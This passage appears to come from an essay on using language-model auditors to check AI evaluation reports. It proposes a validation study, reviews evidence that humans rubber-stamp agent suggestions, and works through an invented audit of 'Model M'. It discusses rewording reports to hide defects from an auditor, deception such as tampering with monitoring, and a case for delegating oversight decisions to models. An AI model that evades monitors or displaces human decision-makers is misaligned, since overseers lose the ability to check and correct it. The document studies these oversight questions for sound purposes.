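Researchers would collect 30 evaluation reports from at least five developers and outside evaluators, including some short and badly written ones. They would use ten to develop the auditor's prompts, freeze its model version, prompts and tools, and then test it on the other 20. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users of LLM judges to disclose when and why they stopped adjusting the judges, which would be sensible here too.

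| Part of the test | Material | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defects | 240 defects, 40 of each kind except omitted evidence | Recall for each kind |
| Rulings on findings | 300 randomly chosen findings from the unaltered reports | Precision |
| Full reading | 600 randomly chosen claims, flagged or not | The real share of defects, and a rough check on recall |
| Past corrections | Original versions of reports that their authors later corrected | Recall for acknowledged errors |
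| Rewording | 60 planted defects that the auditor catches | How easily a writer can hide a defect from it |

Researchers would plant defects in reports and measure how many the auditor catches. People who know the field would write at least half of the defects, and models from companies other than the auditor's would write the rest. Two experts would confirm each defect. The researchers would make six altered copies of each report, with two defects per copy so that the defects don't interfere with each other. If the auditor caught 60% of them, the 95% interval would be about 54% to 66% overall and about 45% to 74% for a single kind of defect. A developer with the internal records could separately test whether the auditor notices omitted evidence, by deleting known concerns from a draft.

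Two experts would independently judge whether the defect described in each finding is real, whether the explanation is right, and whether fixing the defect would change a conclusion. They would not know which auditor produced the finding, and a third expert would settle disagreements. The researchers would include some findings they know to be false, to measure how often a confident explanation persuades the experts.

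In a full reading, two experts would read each of the 600 claims with the evidence for it, before seeing any findings. At ten minutes per claim for each expert, this would take 200 hours in total, making it one of the most expensive parts of the test. If 5% of the claims were defective, the reading would yield only about 30 real defects. That would be too few to measure recall precisely, but enough to show whether recall was far lower on real defects than on planted ones.

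Researchers could test the auditor on reports that were later corrected. The auditor would have no web access, and the researchers would prefer corrections published after its training data ended. Experts would first separate errors that a reader could have found in the text from those that required the underlying data. The researchers should report results for each group separately.

In a rewording test, writers with access to the auditor would reword the reports to try to make each finding disappear without fixing the defect. Experts would confirm that the defect is still there. If the auditor then caught only 20 of the 60 defects, developers could defeat it fairly easily. In that case, someone other than the developer should run it with prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

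The researchers would run the auditor five times on every copy and record its verdicts, reasons and stated confidence each time. They would compare it with a script, the same model given a single plain request, and an expert who has a fixed amount of time per report. The comparison with the plain request is needed to judge whether an elaborate auditor is worth building. The researchers should also publish every planted defect and ruling afterwards, and find new reports for the next test, because future models may train on the published material.

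## Which judgements stay with people, and how to divide the work

Even an automated auditor that did well in such a study would leave some judgements to people, for one or more of three reasons:

- *Accuracy.* The machine makes too many mistakes, so someone has to check its work or do it instead.
- *Access.* The machine lacks information that the judgement requires, such as a run log that the developer won't share or never kept.
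- *Authority.* The judgement is about values or responsibility, such as how much risk the public should bear.

People's greater accuracy is the only reason for leaving judgements to them that has to weaken as models improve. A better model still can't count the runs in a log it can't open, and a weaker model with access to the log may do better. A very good model might correctly predict how most people would answer a question about values, but that wouldn't give it the right to decide for them.

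### Deciding which defects are material

An auditor that knows the correct value can judge whether a defect is material by substituting that value and checking whether any conclusion or decision changes. Suppose again that Model M solved 12 of 40 tasks and that "the capability" means solving at least half, or 20. Correcting a reported 31% to 30% changes no conclusion or decision, because both figures are below half.

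When nobody knows the right value, the auditor can estimate the largest error that the defect could have caused and compare it with the margin, which is eight tasks here. Harmless defects can add up, though. If defect $i$ could have hidden up to $d_i$ successes and the margin is $m$, the defects are safely immaterial together only if

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n < m$$

Suppose a strict judge, some broken tasks and a short time limit could each have made Model M fail three tasks. Correcting one of these problems would raise its score to 15 at most, but correcting all three could raise it to 21. An auditor that assessed each problem separately would rate all three as minor.

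A script can do these sums, but language models are less reliable at estimating how serious a defect is, as the Correctness Checker's results showed. Deciding how large a change matters is a question of authority rather than accuracy. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues note there is no consensus yet on how much an AI model's capabilities must change before it needs a new review. Once people have set a threshold, applying it is mostly arithmetic.

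### Risk, hazardous details, disputes and signatures

Deciding what risk is acceptable is mainly a matter of authority. Suppose a model could show that a release had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The people who would bear that risk and the company that would profit from the release might still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

All three reasons apply to deciding whether to withhold hazardous details. A language model may be wrong about whether a laboratory protocol would help an attacker, it may lack information about what attackers already have, and someone has to weigh the danger against readers' need to check the report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian proposal makes exceptions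 for sensitive details such as biological or cyber test data. The UK institute also lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

SecureBio withholds biological details that are in the BioTIER refusal set, or that it considers hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Software could probably do much of the checking against a written set like this, and people would judge the other cases. The same rules have to cover the audit's findings, because an auditor that quotes its evidence could reveal a hazardous detail from the internal records.

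Experts may disagree because one has made a mistake, they have seen different records, or they value different things. A language model can help by prompting each expert to name evidence that would change their mind. If two security experts disagree about whether attackers get a second try, data on past attacks might settle it. If neither can name such evidence, they probably disagree about values. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when an auditor and a company can't resolve a dispute, and want the company's objections documented.

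Whoever signs an audit takes responsibility for it. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. A signature is useful to readers because the signer could have refused and has a reputation or a licence to lose. A language model can refuse to approve a report, but it has no licence to revoke.

### How people work with automated critics

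In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had language models write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they found without help, according to Recchia and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues caution that the tasks were fairly simple and didn't require deep expertise, which is needed to check a report on biological weapons.

In a more recent randomised study of over 20,000 peer reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, which made them longer and more informative.

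In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe giving one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the main track of AAAI-26, an AI conference. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI system examined five aspects of each paper separately, drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. This cost less than $1 per paper.

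In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they considered the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and the people overseeing them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. We can't tell from the survey whether the others ignored important points or the points were unimportant.

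An automated auditor may find an important error and then leave it out of its summary. In a test with 783 planted errors, a multi-stage review system detected 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. However, the stage that examined a paper's significance found 53.3% of the planted errors of that type, while the final review included only 44.8%. The auditor should therefore keep its full list of findings where a person can check what the summary leaves out.

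#### Rules that reviewers broke

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies at ICML 2026. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the papers and reviewers.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, by 5.5% to 7% according to the abstract and 5.5% to 7.7% according to the introduction. A script could flag this discrepancy. The result is mainly about help with reading and writing, so it doesn't show that automated criticism has no effect on decisions.

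An anonymous survey after the conference is more worrying, because it shows that requiring a person to decide does not ensure that the person does the thinking. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Common reasons were workload, time pressure and uncertainty about the rules. One reviewer admitted that a model may have influenced them to change their final judgement.

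#### Accepting what the machine suggests

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) observed this more directly. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged failures and rated their severity, and a third drafted reports. The average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The students decided for themselves what counted as a success, so part of the increase may have come from the agents influencing their judgement.

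The Detector, the agent that looked for failures, flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges with the chatbot. The students chose the same failure category as the Detector in 96% of the flagged exchanges. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The students may have recorded ratings that they didn't believe. They counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, but they kept or entered a failure category for at least 224 flagged exchanges that they didn't count as successes. They also rated 133 exchanges as high or critical in severity, including at least 82 that they didn't count as successes. No independent experts checked the Detector's verdicts, so the suggestions the students accepted may still have been right.

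This study was about auditing a chatbot, and most of the students were new to the work. Specialists checking a report might be more careful. At ICML, 83.7% of the reviewers who used language models said they checked the output very or extremely carefully, but that figure is self-reported, and it would be better to measure how carefully they checked.

Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people information to think about and giving them a finished judgement to approve. An automated auditor of evaluation reports could show a person the claim and the quoted evidence, and reveal its own verdict only after the person has given theirs. This takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for findings that could be material.

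#### Time spent on false findings

Most of the ICML reviewers who used a language model said it saved them time, but 12.5% said it took them extra time. One person overseeing reviews had avoided using a model because checking its work seemed to take about as long as doing the job without it. In a report audit, the checking time per real defect depends on precision. If a finding takes ten minutes to check and one in four is real, people spend 40 minutes for each real defect.

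Respondents at AAAI-26 complained that wordy AI reviews gave them extra work, so an auditor should put the findings most likely to be material first and keep each one short.

### What practitioners wanted

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners looked through the students' findings on a dashboard and explained what they would need before acting on them.

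Readers disagreed about where to start. One put severity before frequency, another began with the most common type of failure, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. This is direct evidence that materiality depends partly on a reader's responsibilities. An automated auditor therefore shouldn't impose one ranking on everyone. It could let readers sort the findings by the conclusion they affect, their probable size or the type of harm.

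The practitioners also wanted to know what the audit had covered, and to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. The equivalent for a report would be a list of the claims the auditor checked and those it skipped, with the prompts and model version saved so that someone could rerun the checks on a corrected report.

They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, including how up to date the agents' methods were. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Park and colleagues conclude that an audit record should show which parts an agent wrote and what a person accepted or changed. Otherwise, someone comparing two audits can't tell whether the report improved or the auditor changed.

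Four people from one industry can't represent everyone who reads system cards, but their requests take little work to meet if the software saves the necessary information from the start.

### The case for delegating more

The students' behaviour supports an argument for removing people from more of these decisions. If people approve nearly everything, their approval adds delay and false reassurance. It also seems possible to delegate questions of authority. For example, a company could publish a rule against releasing any model that solves half of certain attack tasks, and software might apply it more consistently than managers eager to launch. When experts disagree, a model that has read the same evidence may have as good a claim to decide as any of them.

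The argument about rules is largely right, because once people have chosen the tasks, the bar and the number of attempts, nobody needs to repeat the calculation by hand. But people still have to choose the rule, and there will always be cases that its writers didn't expect. A model might solve just under half of the tasks but be far more useful to attackers than anyone anticipated. One compromise is to let software block a release under the rule but require a person to approve any release, since a mistaken approval could do lasting harm and a mistaken block would only cause a delay.

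Whether a model can settle a dispute between experts depends on what they disagree about. For factual disputes, researchers could give a model old disagreements that later evidence resolved, withhold that evidence, and compare the model's answers with the experts'. If the model did better, that would be a good reason to let it decide similar questions. No such test is possible when experts agree on the facts but differ on how cautious to be. If a model chose a side in such a dispute, readers might mistake a choice about values for a technical result.

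On automatic approval, the study shows that it is easy to design a human check that adds little. The students had 12 minutes and no professional reputation at stake. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results. It is worth testing whether a signature has the same effect when software has done most of the work. Until then, it is better to ask people for fewer decisions and give them enough time for each.

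### Levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model and some non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
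| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Problems in records that nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
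| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

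An automated check of a published report doesn't reach even AAL-1, because it involves no access to the model or to non-public information. It could help auditors prepare for an AAL-1 audit by listing the claims worth their limited time. At AAL-2, an agent could match a run log against the published results and rerun some of the tests. At AAL-3, software could recheck a report whenever the company changed the model. AAL-4 would also require auditors to look for tampering with the automated auditor.

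Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A script could compare the model version in a report with the version in use and mark the affected conclusions as out of date. A person would then decide whether the change was material.

### The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. It sets terms for work by outside evaluators, whereas an assurance level describes how much confidence an audit provides.

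SecureBio helped to develop the standard and has published how it applies its requirements:

- *Access:* it requests versions of the model without safeguards, discloses which versions it tested, and states whether its access was insufficient.
- *Conflicts of interest:* it discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results.
- *Independence:* it chooses its methods and controls its own analysis and public reports.
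- *Transparency:* it gives the tests, tools, settings and results that readers need to interpret its findings.
- *Sensitive information:* developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it indicates whether this materially affects its conclusions.

A language model can look for each of these disclosures in a report, as it would with STREAM, but a person would have to read the contract or talk to the evaluators to confirm them.

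SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that readers see its findings in context. An automated auditor could compare the two documents and flag any unfavourable result the developer left out.

### Who does what

Park and colleagues put each task in an audit into one of three groups. Software does *automated* tasks without a person reviewing each output, people review software's suggestions in *augmented* tasks, and people do *reserved* tasks without an agent's help. The heavy reliance on the agents occurred in augmented tasks, so calling a task "augmented" says little about how much a person contributes. It helps to specify what the person has to decide, as in this table for evaluation reports:

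| Defect | What a machine can do now | Access it needs | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Search for each item in a reporting standard and quote the answer | The report | Whether there was a good reason to leave something out |
| Internal error | Recompute numbers and flag contradictions | The report, plus records to find the right value | Which version is right if the records don't settle it |
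| Unreliable observation | Inspect tasks, regrade answers and look for leaks | Task files, transcripts and individual results | Which answer is correct when experts could disagree |
| Ambiguous definition | Collect uses of a term, suggest readings and recompute the result | The report, plus individual attempts | Which definition suits the purpose |
| Unstated assumption | List possible premises and calculate the effect of some of them | The report, and sometimes new test runs | How likely an important premise is to be false |
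| Unsupported inference | Compare a claim's scope and certainty with the evidence | The report | How much evidence is enough |
| Omitted evidence | Match runs to results and compare a draft with internal discussion | Run logs, messages and abandoned tests | Whether the omission was justified |

Machines do some auditing tasks better than others. They can recompute a percentage with little supervision, but a list of possible premises they produce is only a starting point for an expert.

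### Model M from start to finish

Here is the invented passage again:

> Model M solved 31% of 40 attack tasks, one attempt each, as graded by a language model. It therefore lacks the capability and poses low risk.

Suppose an outside team audits it with access to the run log and transcripts. The results below are also invented.

1. A script flags 31% as impossible. An agent counts 12 passes in 40 transcripts, so the score should be 30%. The error is immaterial.
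2. A language model finds no description of the prompts, the tools or the judge. The evaluators provide all three but ask the team to keep two prompts out of the public report as hazardous. A security specialist reads the prompts, agrees, and confirms that readers can interpret the result without them.
3. The model also flags "the capability" as undefined. The evaluators explain that it means solving at least half of all attack tasks of this kind. The specialist considers that a reasonable bar for this test.
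4. A script compares the passage with the run log and finds four more runs, each with a slightly different prompt. The evaluators had published the lowest score.
5. An agent regrades all 200 answers with a different language model. An expert settles the disagreements and checks a random sample of the other answers. The published run falls from 12 solved tasks to 8, and the other runs have 10, 11, 12 and 13.
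6. The agent lists the premises behind "lacks the capability", including that more attempts wouldn't raise the score to half. It then counts the tasks that Model M solved at least once in the five runs, and finds 22, or 55%. The specialist judges that attackers could usually retry, because they could practise on their own copy of the software.
7. A script calculates a 95% interval of about 40% to 69% for the share of similar tasks that Model M would solve at least once in five such runs. The interval includes values on both sides of the bar, so the evidence doesn't show that Model M lacks the capability. The language model finds no evidence at all for "low risk".

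The judge's mistakes had made Model M look more capable, and the missing runs had made it look less capable. Correcting only the grading would have strengthened a conclusion that the full records don't support. The team therefore proposes this wording:

> In five runs with different prompts, Model M solved 8 to 13 of 40 attack tasks per run, and 22 of the 40 at least once. We cannot conclude that it lacks the capability. We have not assessed the risk from attackers who use the model.

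The evaluators can object before publication, and the lead auditor records their objections. The developer's managers then have to decide whether to release Model M, test it further or add safeguards, and they can no longer cite this test as evidence that the risk is low. The lead auditor signs the audit and adds that the team looked for runs only in the log, so it can't rule out runs that weren't logged.
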